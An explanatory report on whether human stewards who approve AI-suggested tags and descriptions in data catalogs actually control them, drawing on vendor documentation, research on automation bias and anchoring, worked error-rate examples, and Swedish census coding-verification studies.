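# AI suggestions and human approval in data governance: does suggest-then-confirm keep people in control?

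## How suggest-then-confirm works and what oversight would require

Data governance is the work of deciding what an organisation's data means, who may use it and how long to keep it. A large organisation has more tables than any one person can know, so its staff record facts about each table, such as what its columns mean, who owns it and whether it is sensitive. These facts are called metadata, and people look them up in a searchable inventory called a data catalog.

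The UK government's guidance *Data ownership model* (2026) divides responsibility for data among three roles. A data owner, usually a senior official, is accountable for the data and approves changes to it. A data steward, who knows the subject matter, maintains definitions and standards day to day. A data custodian runs the systems that store the data and enforces the owner's access rules. In many data catalogs, an AI system now drafts the metadata, and the steward's job is to approve it. In this arrangement, called suggest-then-confirm, a machine proposes an item, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. The process is quick and leaves the final decision to a person, but it is harder to establish whether that gives the person control.

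### A column called cust_ref

For example, a table of orders in a retailer's database might have a column named "cust_ref" that contains values such as 4471902. An AI system proposes the tag "personal data" for the column, and a steward must accept or reject it.

Whether cust_ref is personal data is harder to judge than it looks, because it depends on what else the retailer holds. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If cust_ref points to a customer table with names and addresses, it identifies people. If it numbers wholesale buyers that are all companies, it may not. Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025), in *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, give a parallel case: a device number in an inventory of office equipment looks like a plain serial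 number until someone links the inventory to the records of which employee has which device, even though the column itself stays the same.

The tag also triggers other actions. On the cloud data platform Snowflake, an administrator can attach a masking rule, which hides values from unauthorised users, to a tag. According to Snowflake's *Introduction to sensitive data classification*, masking starts automatically once the classifier applies the tag. Its competitor Databricks supports similar rules, and its *Data Classification* page links to example code that uses the classifier's results to find and delete personal data under the GDPR.

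Suppose cust_ref is personal and the steward wrongly rejects the tag. Analysts without clearance can then read the column. The retention schedule for personal data and the report listing where the company keeps such data both omit it. When a customer asks the company to delete her records, her number may stay in the orders table. Wrongly accepting the tag usually does less harm, but analysts lose access to a harmless code they need for joining tables, and a deletion rule may destroy records the company had good reason to keep.

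### Six steps and who controls them

The steward's click is the fourth of six steps, and other people settle most of what happens in the other five.

The software first reads column names, sample values and sometimes documents, and produces possible tags. IBM's *Automatic term assignment* describes several methods that the company's catalog can run side by side: name matching, data classes, a model trained on earlier assignments, a language model, and rules that the customer writes. The choice of method matters because name matching can connect a column called CREDNUM to the term "Credit Card Number", but it can do nothing with a column called COL1, even one full of email addresses. At this stage, the vendor controls the models, and the customer's administrators control which methods run and on which tables.

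The software then filters the candidates by confidence score. By default, IBM's software suggests a term when the score passes 75% and assigns it when the score passes 90%. The second number is an auto-commit threshold, above which the tag takes effect before any human review. A project administrator can change both numbers. With these defaults, a "personal data" tag for cust_ref at 92% is already in the catalog when the steward arrives, one at 80% waits for the steward's decision, and one at 70% is not shown.

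A system can also filter suggestions by the type of evidence behind them instead of by a confidence score. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) presents Rosetta, a system that works out what undocumented columns mean. It commits a finding only when the type of evidence behind it is strong enough, and queues the rest for a person. For instance, a checksum can prove that a column contains valid bank account numbers, but not what the business uses them for.

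The interface then shows the steward the suggestion, along with whatever details its designers chose to include. The review screen of Ataccama, another catalog vendor, lists the suggested term, the confidence and the column. A steward who sees only "personal data, 88%, cust_ref" cannot tell whether the reference number links to a customer table. Databricks can also show sample values, but only to users with permission to see them. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means some reviewers will judge a column without seeing its data.

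The scores shown to reviewers can also mislead them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) gives a synthetic example from building controls in which AI agents argue over the label for a temperature sensor. The two leading labels scored 0.045 and 0.044, but the demonstration software rescaled these and displayed them as 1.00 and 0.99. Akhtar and Freeman warn that a reviewer might take the rescaled scores for high confidence. The equipment manual supported the second-place label.

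The fourth step is the human decision, which is formally the steward's. But managers decide how many suggestions she must clear in a day, and some tools let her clear them in bulk.

After that, the system commits the result, and the masking and deletion rules act on it. Ataccama's software automatically publishes decisions made on its review screen and logs who made them. Akhtar and Freeman object that the record of a one-click approval shows that a person approved but not what she checked. They propose a fuller record that includes the evidence behind each suggestion, the steward's changes and her reasons, which would let an auditor reconstruct a decision. They have not measured whether it improves decisions.

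In the last step, reuse, people's decisions become training data or precedents for later suggestions. In a project that trains on its own reviews, IBM's software retrains its model at the next run once people have marked at least 21 more columns as reviewed. Ataccama's *Term Suggestions* describes a feedback loop with a default target acceptance rate of 90%. If users accept a larger share of suggestions, the software loosens its criteria and proposes more terms with less certainty, and if they accept a smaller share, it tightens the criteria.

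If a steward accepts every suggestion without looking, her approval rate rises above the target, so the software sends her weaker suggestions, and she accepts those too. The loop works only if people reject wrong suggestions, as Ataccama tells its users. Akhtar and Freeman propose adding a gate so that only verified decisions become precedents and a reviewer can later demote a bad one. Without the gate, a single wrong label in their setting could spread to every unit of the same equipment model. Their demonstration software doesn't yet include it.

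### Two ways to get a suggestion wrong

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the steward either lets it stand or doesn't. That gives four outcomes.

| | Steward accepts | Steward rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | A: correct tag enters the catalog | B: overcorrection |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | C: miss | D: error caught |

The miss rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, C / (C + D). The overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects or changes, B / (A + B). Both errors are familiar from research on people who supervise AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) attributes misses to relying too much on the machine, and overcorrection to trusting it too little or to overconfidence in one's own judgment.

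In a hypothetical example, a steward reviews 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. She accepts 880 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, so her miss rate is 60% and her overcorrection rate is about 2%. Neither rate can be calculated from her 94% acceptance rate alone. She has caught 40 errors and introduced 20, so the catalog has 20 fewer errors than it would without her review, assuming she replaces the wrong tags she catches with right ones.

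Now give the same steward a better AI, with only 10 wrong suggestions in 1,000. At the same two rates she catches 4 errors and spoils about 22 good tags. The review step now does net damage. In general, if w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, m the miss rate and o the overcorrection rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

(1 − m) × w > o × (1 − w).

This treats every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. Exposing four columns of personal data may well matter more than needlessly masking 22 columns. Still, the same review habit can improve results when the suggester is mediocre and make them worse when it is good.

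Cell D also includes edits in which a steward replaces one wrong tag with another, which leaves the catalog no better. An ordinary approval log isn't enough to fill in the table because it doesn't record which suggestions were right.

### Columns that never reach the queue

The table has no cell for a column that the AI didn't suggest tagging. Suppose the system classifies cust_ref as not personal and proposes no tag. If the tool lists only proposed tags, the steward sees no entry for cust_ref and has nothing to reject.

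This tends to happen with columns like cust_ref. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested detection tools on 2,061 columns from 66 real-world tables. Google's commercial tool, Cloud DLP, found 63% of the sensitive columns. Their own method, in which a language model first identifies the type of data and then reconsiders it in the context of the whole table, found 94% with the model that missed the fewest. But most of the models they tried had trouble with generic identifiers, recognising the type but then classifying the column as harmless. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues saw OpenAI's GPT-4o make the same kind of mistake with columns named "userid" and "customer_id.13", probably because the names were generic. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

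Careful review of the AI's suggestions cannot catch the personal columns it missed. If the AI proposes a tag for a share r of the personal columns, and the steward wrongly rejects a share o of those proposals, the share that ends up correctly tagged is r × (1 − o). Cloud DLP proposed tags for 63% of personal columns, so even a steward who made no mistakes would end up with only 63% correctly tagged.

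Tuning a tool in response to stewards' complaints makes this worse. Stewards see false alarms but not omissions, so they naturally ask for a higher suggestion threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases omissions. IBM advises customers to choose a threshold at which "not too many true positives are missed", but to count the missed ones, someone has to go through the columns that have no suggestion.

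Leaving some metadata blank can still be the right choice. Helwig removed the names from 680 columns and scored each system by how much of the original, human-written field names it recovered. Rosetta scored 0.475 on the 42% of columns it answered for. The same language model without Rosetta's checks answered for 94% of the columns and scored 0.223. That is a good reason to leave some descriptions blank, because an analyst who finds a blank knows to ask somebody. A blank sensitivity tag is more dangerous, because a masking rule that depends on tags leaves an untagged column readable.

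One defence is to mask new tables by default. Databricks documents a setup in which every new table starts with the status "pending", and a rule masks all of its columns, tagged or not, while it has that status. A sensitive column that the AI missed therefore stays masked until someone clears the table. After that, its protection depends on how carefully that person checked the columns the AI didn't flag.

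### Why people agree with a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the automated answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, the steward sees "personal data, 88%", takes the score to mean the checking is done, and never opens the customer table. Experiments have found the effect in trained professionals, including pilots and doctors.

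Anchoring is the tendency for the first value a person sees to influence their later judgment. It doesn't depend on trust in machines, since a number from a colleague can have the same effect. Suppose the AI proposes keeping cust_ref for seven years, when the steward would have chosen two on her own. She thinks seven is too long, changes it to five, and feels that she has exercised independent judgment. The log records a correction, but the final value is closer to the AI's proposal than to what she would have chosen without it.

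The distinction affects which remedies can work. Warning stewards that the AI makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but it can't undo the effect of having seen the seven. Suggest-then-confirm is a form of dependent review, in which the checker sees the proposed answer while checking. In the alternative, independent review, the steward writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's and comparing the two. This takes much more time, which the suggestions were meant to save.

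### From approval to oversight

Formal approval only requires a person with the right role to click "accept". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, asks for more. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the system's decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is deciding on its own and apply safeguards accordingly.

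Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a supervisor has to meet. She needs causal power, meaning she can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see when she should. She also needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on dull work, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. Their argument is conceptual, but the EDPS describes real failures that fit it. Polish employment advisers had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent out automated welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

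A working definition of meaningful oversight is therefore review by someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to change a wrong outcome, and who does so often enough to matter. For cust_ref, the reviewer needs to see sample values and the link to the customer table, and to have enough time to follow that link. She needs to understand why a bare number can count as personal data. She also needs the authority to reject the tag without having to justify herself to a manager who wants the queue empty, and to add a tag that the AI never proposed.

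The definition needs its final clause because an organisation can supply all four of these and still have reviewers who rubber-stamp suggestions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system. It also recommends testing reviewers without the system's help and giving them simulated anomalies. But the EDPS adds that a system which needs constant human correction isn't ready for use, so frequent overrides aren't a good sign either. "Often enough" therefore has to mean often relative to the number of wrong suggestions, which the miss rate measures. A steward who rejects one suggestion in a hundred has made no mistakes if that was the only wrong one.

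## AI suggestions in company data catalogs

Data catalogs differ widely in how much a steward must review before suggested values take effect. In some, the steward is expected to decide on each one. In others, an administrator approves an instruction, and the software then fills in thousands of fields without anyone confirming each one.

### What the markers show

IBM's catalog uses coloured markers to distinguish the software's work from people's. According to IBM's *Reviewing metadata enrichment results*, a purple dot means that the software assigned a business term or data class automatically, and a purple square means the same for a description or display name. A suggested description stays in its own column until somebody accepts it. It then moves to the main description column and gets a blue dot.

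This makes it easy to tell reviewed descriptions from unreviewed ones while people are working on a project. But the blue dot marks both descriptions that a steward wrote from scratch and those she accepted unchanged. It also disappears when someone publishes the table to the catalog, so colleagues who look up the table there can't use it to tell how the description was produced.

IBM also lets users mark tables and columns as reviewed, and they can do this for many tables at once. A table's status is independent of its columns' status, so a table can be marked as reviewed even if nobody has reviewed its columns. Once someone marks an item as reviewed, later runs of the software do not change its business terms.

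### Accepting in bulk

Another vendor's product page, DataGalaxy's *AI data steward*, advertises a single screen where stewards can accept or reject suggestions in bulk, including classifications of personal data. Hovering over a type of suggestion in DataGalaxy's suggestions panel brings up buttons to accept or reject every suggestion of that type. Documentation for an older version of Ataccama's catalog recommends bulk decisions so that users don't have "to inspect each attribute individually".

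Bulk acceptance is sometimes reasonable. If 400 tables each have a "created_at" column and the AI proposes the same description for all of them, a steward can check the pattern and a few examples. The column cust_ref needs its own check because whether it identifies a person depends on which table it links to. DataGalaxy's buttons group suggestions by type, not by the evidence behind them, so one click can approve "personal data" tags for columns that each need a different check.

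DataGalaxy's *Automatic description generation with human validation* explains that a steward must accept a suggested description before editing it. A count of acceptances would therefore include drafts that the steward thought were wrong.

The same tool drafts a description for an item only if each of two kinds of link connects it to at least one item that already has a description. This is a good way to avoid guessing, but every accepted description becomes context for drafts about linked items, so a wrong one can influence those drafts.

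### How long careful review would take

Vendors offer bulk approval because catalogs are very large. Helwig scanned 2,996 public tables with 39,157 columns, or about 13 per table. At that rate, a company with 10,000 tables would have about 130,000 columns. Suppose the AI makes one suggestion per column and a steward has four hours a week, or about 200 hours a year, to review them. The review times below are assumptions, not measurements.

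| Time per suggestion | What the steward has time for | Total hours | Years for one steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Reading the tag and the column name | 181 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | Looking at sample values | 1,083 | 5.4 |
| 2 minutes | Following a link to another table | 4,333 | 21.7 |

Ten stewards would need just over two years to give every column a two-minute review, assuming the company added no new columns. They could finish five-second reviews in about five weeks, but five seconds isn't enough to find out whether cust_ref refers to people or companies. A manager who asks for the whole catalog by the end of the quarter is in effect choosing the five-second review, regardless of what the policy document requires.

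### Approving a rule instead of each item

The catalog vendor Alation goes further in *What Is Automated Data Curation?* (2026), where it argues that suggest-then-confirm still leaves a person as the bottleneck because someone has to act on every item. Alation assumes five minutes per catalog object, so the 130,000 columns above would take 10,833 hours.

In Alation's alternative, an administrator writes a rule that gives its purpose, the tables it covers and an instruction for each field, such as when to call a column sensitive. AI agents then produce a value and a confidence score for every item. The administrator previews some of the results, adjusts the instructions until satisfied, and runs the rule. The software fills only empty fields and logs the old and new values for every change.

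Alation says that someone reviews each result before it enters the catalog, but in the procedure it describes, the administrator previews only a sample. According to Alation's *Manage Curation Rules*, she searches for an object and selects it to see the proposed changes. If 2% of the values are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no errors, and running the rule on 130,000 columns would then write 2,600 wrong values. She may learn even less from a sample she picks by hand, because she will probably pick tables she knows.

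Still, this can be better than the five-second review, because an administrator can spend ten minutes on each of 30 columns and, if she finds a mistake, correct the instruction for every column at once. She is likely to catch errors that recur across many tables, but much less likely to catch an error that depends on one table's links, as with cust_ref.

The instruction itself can contain a mistake. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, published part of its tagging system's prompt in *LLM-powered data classification for data entities at scale*. Under the definition of the tag for government-issued ID numbers, the model must never apply it to merchant IDs, but the worked example in the same prompt applies it to a column called "merchant_id". The mistake may exist only in the published excerpt, but an administrator has to find this kind of error in the instruction, because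 nobody will check the columns one by one.

Mistakes that get into the catalog tend to stay there. When Alation's software runs again, it skips any field that already has a value, whether a person or the software wrote it. Collibra's documentation, *Automatic acceptance and rejection of classification suggestions*, notes that rerunning the classifier doesn't update accepted classifications, and IBM's software treats reviewed terms similarly. These rules keep stewards' work from being overwritten, but they also mean that a better model won't correct a wrong value someone has already accepted.

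### Where the thresholds sit

A company can set an auto-commit threshold so that people review only doubtful suggestions, a middle option between reviewing all of them and reviewing a sample. Collibra lets customers set one threshold for automatic acceptance and another for automatic rejection. In its example, the software accepts suggestions at 75% confidence or higher and rejects those at 49% or lower, so the rejected ones never appear for the column. Collibra advises customers to start with manual decisions and switch on automatic ones only when they are comfortable with the results.

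Alation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives a threshold of 75%, below which the software doesn't apply a result, and customers can't change it. A "personal data" tag for cust_ref at 80% would therefore wait for a steward's approval under IBM's default settings, but it would take effect without that approval under Collibra's example settings or in an Alation rule. The three scores aren't comparable, since each vendor calculates its own. To learn how often suggestions scored at 80% are right, a customer has to check a sample of them against the correct answers.

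*What Is Agentic Data Stewardship?*, by Atlan, also a catalog vendor, organizes stewardship around thresholds. It describes four levels of oversight. At the first, people do everything by hand. At the second, they check every AI draft. At the third, agents propose changes and a steward must approve each one. At the fourth, agents do routine work unsupervised and put only the cases they couldn't settle in an exception queue for the steward. Atlan would require a person to approve a change to a sensitivity label, but would let through a draft description of a less important table with occasional checks.

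Atlan acknowledges that reviewers tire when too many items arrive, and that approval "turns into a click". It also acknowledges that an exception queue contains only the problems that some check detected, so a mistake the AI makes with high confidence never reaches it. Atlan therefore tells stewards to sample the automatically approved work as well.

*BatteryLake* offers a way to calculate what such a policy leaves behind. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting and standardising battery-ageing data, accepts metadata above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. If c is the share accepted automatically and r is the error rate among those, the remaining error in the whole collection is

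r × c.

The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. Using the miss rate m and overcorrection rate o from the previous section, and writing q for the share of queued suggestions that are wrong, the remaining error becomes

r × c + (1 − c) × [m × q + o × (1 − q)].

Suppose the software accepts 80% of the 130,000 suggestions automatically, with 1% of them wrong, and queues the other 26,000 for human review, with 20% of them wrong. At two minutes each, the queue takes 867 hours to review, compared with 4,333 for all the suggestions. With perfect reviewers, 0.8% of the catalog ends up wrong. With the hypothetical steward from the previous section, who misses 60% of errors and spoils about 2% of good suggestions, 3.6% ends up wrong, and most of the remaining errors are ones she reviewed and approved.

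Even so, she is right to spend her time on the queue. A fifth of its suggestions are wrong, so she catches 2,080 errors there and introduces about 460. If she also had to review the automatically accepted items, she would catch about 400 errors among them and introduce about 2,300.

### Rosetta's evidence tiers

A threshold is only as reliable as the score it applies to, and a language model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Rosetta, Helwig's system for undocumented columns, limits the confidence score according to the kind of evidence behind a finding.

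Rosetta first samples up to 5,000 values from a column and records their structure, such as their length and the kinds of characters in them. It then compares the values with about 25 known patterns, including several with checksums. If no pattern fits, a language model proposes a meaning for the column and a rule for what its values should look like. Rosetta discards the proposal unless at least 90% of the sampled values follow the rule.

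Up to seven further checks for evidence that supports or contradicts the finding cover sources such as documentation, neighbouring columns and past queries. The results determine which of eight tiers the finding falls into, and each tier caps the finding's confidence.

| Tier | Strongest evidence | Confidence cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's reading of the column's values | 0.50 |
| 1 | Values match a known pattern | 0.60 |
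| 2 | A loosely related passage in documentation | 0.70 |
| 3 | Neighbouring columns are consistent with it | 0.75 |
| 4 | Values pass a checksum | 0.85 |
| 5 | Documentation states the meaning directly | 0.90 |
| 6 | At least three later queries accepted it, with no rejections | 0.95 |
| 7 | A person explicitly accepted it | 1.00 |

The final confidence is the smaller of the raw score and the cap. If the software scores its reading of cust_ref as a customer number at 0.95, but its only evidence is the values, the cap lowers the confidence to 0.50. By default, Rosetta automatically commits findings at tier 3 or above and puts the others, including this one, in a queue for human review. If a data dictionary defined cust_ref as the customer's reference number, the same finding would reach tier 5 and enter the catalog with a confidence of 0.90.

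If the steward accepts the queued finding, it rises to tier 7 and its confidence cap becomes 1.00. A finding can't reach tier 7 any other way. In an earlier version, a mistake allowed a person's past acceptance of one value to give full confidence to new, unrelated guesses. Helwig fixed this by requiring that the acceptance apply to the exact value and still be in force.

The top tier ranks a click above a checksum or a written definition as evidence. That would be justified if the steward had opened the customer table. In the hypothetical queue above, though, only about 87% of the suggestions the steward accepts are right, and all of them would qualify for a cap of 1.00.

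Rosetta also uses these confidence scores when it handles questions about the data. It adds up weighted signals to determine whether to answer, ask for confirmation or refuse. The average confidence of the catalog entries involved has a weight of 0.18, so raising them all from 0.50 to 1.00 adds 0.09 to the total. Rosetta answers without asking at a total of 0.60 or 0.65, depending on the kind of question, so a few carelessly accepted suggestions can make it answer when it would otherwise have asked for confirmation.

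The tiers controlled less than the design suggests. In the first version Helwig tested, the software put every column description on tier 0 and committed it anyway, bypassing the auto-commit rule. It relied instead on a prompt that told the language model to decline when it was unsure. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Rosetta described 42% of the columns. When Helwig switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share rose to 82%, but the descriptions recovered less of the original documentation.

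Helwig then wrote the rule into the software, which withholds any description that lacks structural evidence, whatever the model writes. Sonnet's share fell to 39%. The rule also withheld some correct descriptions, and it is off by default. A company buying a catalog has reason to ask whether limits on automatic changes are set in code or in a prompt, because a limit in a prompt can weaken when the vendor changes the model.

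### When adding a person lowered the score

Helwig also reports a small comparison in which human work made Rosetta perform worse. The comparison used 25 test questions and a fictional healthcare company's database with 171 columns. For each question, it measured whether Rosetta correctly chose to answer, ask for confirmation or refuse.

| Who documented the columns | Right responses out of 25 |
|---|---|
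| A team of AI agents | 22 |
| One human expert | 19 |
| The AI agents, then the human expert | 20 |

The agents described all 171 columns in 16 minutes for $2.89, while the expert described 47 in one to two hours. Helwig attributes the drop from 22 to 20 to the expert's descriptions, which were shorter and less specific than the agents'.

This is weak evidence about people in general, because it comes from one unpaid expert and the drop was two questions. A later automated run for the same company got 24 out of 25, so a difference of two can occur without human involvement. Helwig calls the result reproducible but treats the comparison as suggestive. The expert also wrote descriptions instead of accepting or rejecting proposed ones, so the comparison doesn't measure approval.

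It does show a risk in the design. If a system always ranks a person's contribution above the machine's, a hurried human description can replace a better machine-written one, and the catalog will then show higher confidence in the worse description. Asking the expert to correct only specific errors might have avoided this.

### Contesting the arguments behind a suggestion

Akhtar and Freeman propose that the steward review the arguments about a label as well as the label itself, an approach they call contestable governance. AI agents submit separate arguments for and against each possible label, and each argument cites its source. The steward can accept, reject or edit any argument, or add her own. The software recalculates each label's score after every change and selects the label with the highest score, but nothing enters the catalog until she authorises it.

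Their synthetic warranty example concerns a broken air handler, a machine that heats or cools air for a building. Someone has to record why it failed. The two candidate causes are a drifting temperature sensor and a loose linkage on the damper, the flap that controls airflow. The agents submit eight arguments, each with a base score between 0 and 1 that Akhtar and Freeman chose for illustration.

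| Candidate | Argument | For or against | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The claim has a temperature fault code | For | 0.70 |
| Sensor | A technician replaced the sensor | For | 0.65 |
| Sensor | A service bulletin's title mentions sensor drift | For | 0.80 |
| Sensor | The damper stayed still when told to move | Against | 0.75 |
| Sensor | The bulletin covers other serial numbers | Against | 0.75 |
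| Linkage | The damper's position didn't match its commands | For | 0.80 |
| Linkage | The technician saw a loose linkage | For | 0.85 |
| Linkage | The fault code points to a sensor | Against | 0.70 |

Within each candidate, arguments on the same side support one another, and arguments on opposite sides attack one another. Every argument starts with its base score b as its strength. In each round, the software calculates a new strength:

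new strength = sig(b + 0.3 × supporters − 0.3 × attackers)

Here "supporters" and "attackers" are the sums of those arguments' current strengths, and sig(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the fault-code argument in favour of the sensor, the supporters add up to 1.45 and the attackers to 1.50, so the first round gives

sig(0.70 + 0.435 − 0.45) = sig(0.685) ≈ 0.665.

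By the tenth round the strengths have settled, and this one is 0.683. A candidate's total is the sum of the strengths in its favour minus the sum of those against it:

Sensor: 0.683 + 0.673 + 0.703 − 0.576 − 0.576 = 0.907

Linkage comes to 0.839, so the software would choose the sensor, which is the wrong answer.

The steward now reads the bulletin and sees that it covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, while this machine's number ends in 2407, so she rejects the argument based on the bulletin's title. She also adds an argument from the technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't clear the fault. The software gives her argument a base score of 0.85. The sensor's total falls to −1.016, the linkage stays at 0.839, and the software selects the linkage.

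Rejecting the bulletin argument would have been enough, since the same formula gives the sensor about −0.04 without the steward's added argument. Lowering the bulletin argument's base score to zero instead would leave the sensor at about 0.65, because an argument with a base score of zero still has a strength of around 0.5 and continues to support its neighbours. Deleting an argument therefore has a far larger effect than lowering its base score, and deleting a sound argument can do as much harm as the steward's deletion did good here.

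The totals also depend on how the agents divide up the evidence. For example, the fault code and the replaced sensor come from the same claim record but count as two arguments. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that repeated evidence can inflate a total this way, and that the totals are neither probabilities nor measures of accuracy.

The decision record keeps the evidence, the steward's reasons, both candidates' totals before and after the review, and the rejected argument, marked as rejected. If the linkage tag later proved wrong, an investigator could learn far more from this record than from a blue dot in IBM's catalog, because the record shows that the steward relied on the serial numbers and the technician's note.

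This approach addresses a weakness of the one-click screen by showing the steward the evidence and the objections to it. She doesn't have to think of checking the serial number if an agent has already raised it. But the approach works only if she reads the arguments. If she accepts all eight, their strengths stay the same and the software selects the sensor, though the record would show that she changed nothing.

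It would also take time. In Akhtar and Freeman's building example, 18 of 247 data points are ambiguous enough for the full procedure, and the others get a shorter review. At the same rate, about 9,500 of the 130,000 columns would need the full procedure. If each took ten minutes, that would be roughly 1,600 hours, plus the shorter reviews. The published software runs the full procedure on a single data point, and the warranty record is a proposal. Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured the effects on workload or decision quality.

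### How often stewards catch errors

No published study appears to measure how often stewards in a working data catalog catch wrong suggestions. The companies that have reported results counted only how much stewards accepted or changed.

One such report, *Leveraging Retrieval Augmented Generative LLMs for Automated Metadata Description Generation* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), comes from staff at the investment company Fidelity. They gave data stewards AI-written descriptions of 892 columns and asked them to make any edits needed. The stewards judged 786 of the descriptions (88%) acceptable as they were or with minor edits. The other 106 needed major edits, so the results contain no outright rejections.

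The stewards had the draft in front of them, and nobody checked their final versions against descriptions written independently. Other figures in the same paper give some idea of why this matters. Singh and colleagues also compared AI drafts for 8,088 other columns with those columns' existing descriptions, using a similarity score on which identical texts get 1. Drafts from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.67, while the AI drafts that stewards edited scored about 0.9 against the edited versions.

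Both anchoring and good editing would produce this pattern. A column can be described correctly in many ways, and a steward has no reason to rewrite a description that is already correct. The two sets of columns also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the stewards missed.

Grab has reported on a much larger system in daily use. Its software scanned more than 20,000 tables and other data sources in the first month, and reminded their owners every week to verify the tags. Owners changed fewer than one tag per table on average in the tables they acknowledged. Grab presents this as a sign of accuracy, and it may be one, but the average would also be low if owners clicked "acknowledge" without looking, and it excludes tables whose owners ignored the reminders.

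Grab's estimate of the time saved also leaves out the time owners still had to spend on verification. Grab assumes that an owner needs two minutes to classify a table or other data source by hand, and estimates that about 360 working days are saved per year. That total matches 350 items a day for 250 working days, with the full two minutes saved on each item.

Grab's later article, *Metasense V2*, reports very low misclassification rates and concludes that owners can trust the tags more and spend less time on them. An alarm goes off if the rate rises above a set level. Grab doesn't explain how it measures the rate. Its data governance office has classified some data by hand, and comparing the tags with those classifications would be a real check. But if the rate depends on owners' corrections, it will fall as they review less, and the alarm won't go off.

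Grab also gives an example of an error that attentive owners could miss. Columns of business email addresses sometimes contained personal ones, with people's legal names in them, and Grab thought even human reviewers would find this hard to detect. An owner who sees the column name "business email" and a tag that fits it has little reason to look further. To find out how often owners miss such errors, someone has to establish the right answers separately from the review, as researchers did in older work on coding census forms and death certificates.

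## Census and death-certificate coding

Statistics offices used a form of suggest-then-confirm decades before AI, with a clerk making the suggestions. People answered the census question about occupation in their own words, and a clerk called a coder assigned each answer a number from a fixed list of categories. A second clerk, the verifier, read the answer and the coder's number, then confirmed or changed the number.

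*Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports that coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and that error rates of 10 to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry. An error here means a code that doesn't match the written answer, whether or not the answer is true, so if a dentist writes "brain surgeon", the code for brain surgeons is correct.

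The verifier's check is a form of dependent review, which statisticians call dependent verification. In their version of independent review, a rule such as a majority vote among the coders decides which number stands. Lyberg reports that verifiers who saw the assigned number tended not to correct it when it was wrong. As a rule of thumb, Statistics Sweden assumed that verifiers missed 50% of errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) describes later experiments in which checkers of coded answers again missed at least half of the errors.

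The same researchers tested people who were told to check a list of housing units and add any that were missing. These checkers added 81% of the missing units. A steward whose screen lists only the AI's proposed tags is not told to look for missing ones.

### What carries over to machine suggestions

Some reasons checkers agree with a proposed answer apply whether a person or an AI produced it. Confirming a number takes less effort than replacing it, and seeing the proposed number can anchor the checker's judgment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) apply the statisticians' theory of dependent review to people who check AI-suggested labels.

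A verifier who changed a colleague's code might be recording an error that counted in the colleague's evaluation, whereas a steward reviewing software's suggestions has no such reason to hold back. But she may trust software more than she would trust a new clerk. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, while a model can make the same mistake on every similar item. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators made more systematic errors when they started from a machine's labels than when they worked alone. A repeated mistake may be easy to spot once a reviewer has noticed it, but until then it gets through every time.

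An error may also do more harm in a data catalog than in a census table, because people use a catalog to find particular items, such as every column of personal data. In a census table, a miner coded as a painter and a painter coded as a miner cancel out, but both errors matter when somebody uses the file to look up individuals. Lyberg describes a health study that needs to find all the miners, stonecutters and house painters in an area. Its list would include people from other occupations and, worse, omit miners filed under the wrong number.

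### The 1965 Swedish census

Until 1967, Statistics Sweden largely took dependent review for granted. That year, its researchers tested the method on forms from the 1965 census that verifiers had already checked. They sampled forms from four groups covering about 70% of the population and had three especially skilled coders recode them independently of one another. The researchers treated a number as correct if at least two of the three coders chose it, and an expert decided if all three differed. They then compared this answer with the original coder's number and with the number left after verification.

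The study covered four variables. Lyberg gives detailed results from one of the four samples for an easy variable (a person's relationship to the head of the household) and a hard one (the industry the person worked in).

| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Length of code | 1 digit | 3 digits |
| Codes compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before verification | 19 (1.6%) | 80 (14.6%) |
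| Wrong after verification | 9 | 53 |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 34% |

Verification removed a smaller share of the errors in industry codes than in relationship codes, and industry codes had far more errors to begin with. Nearly 10% of industry codes were still wrong after verification. The table shows net figures, so if verifiers also changed some correct codes to wrong ones, they caught slightly more errors than it shows. Their miss rate was therefore at most 47% for relationship and 66% for industry.

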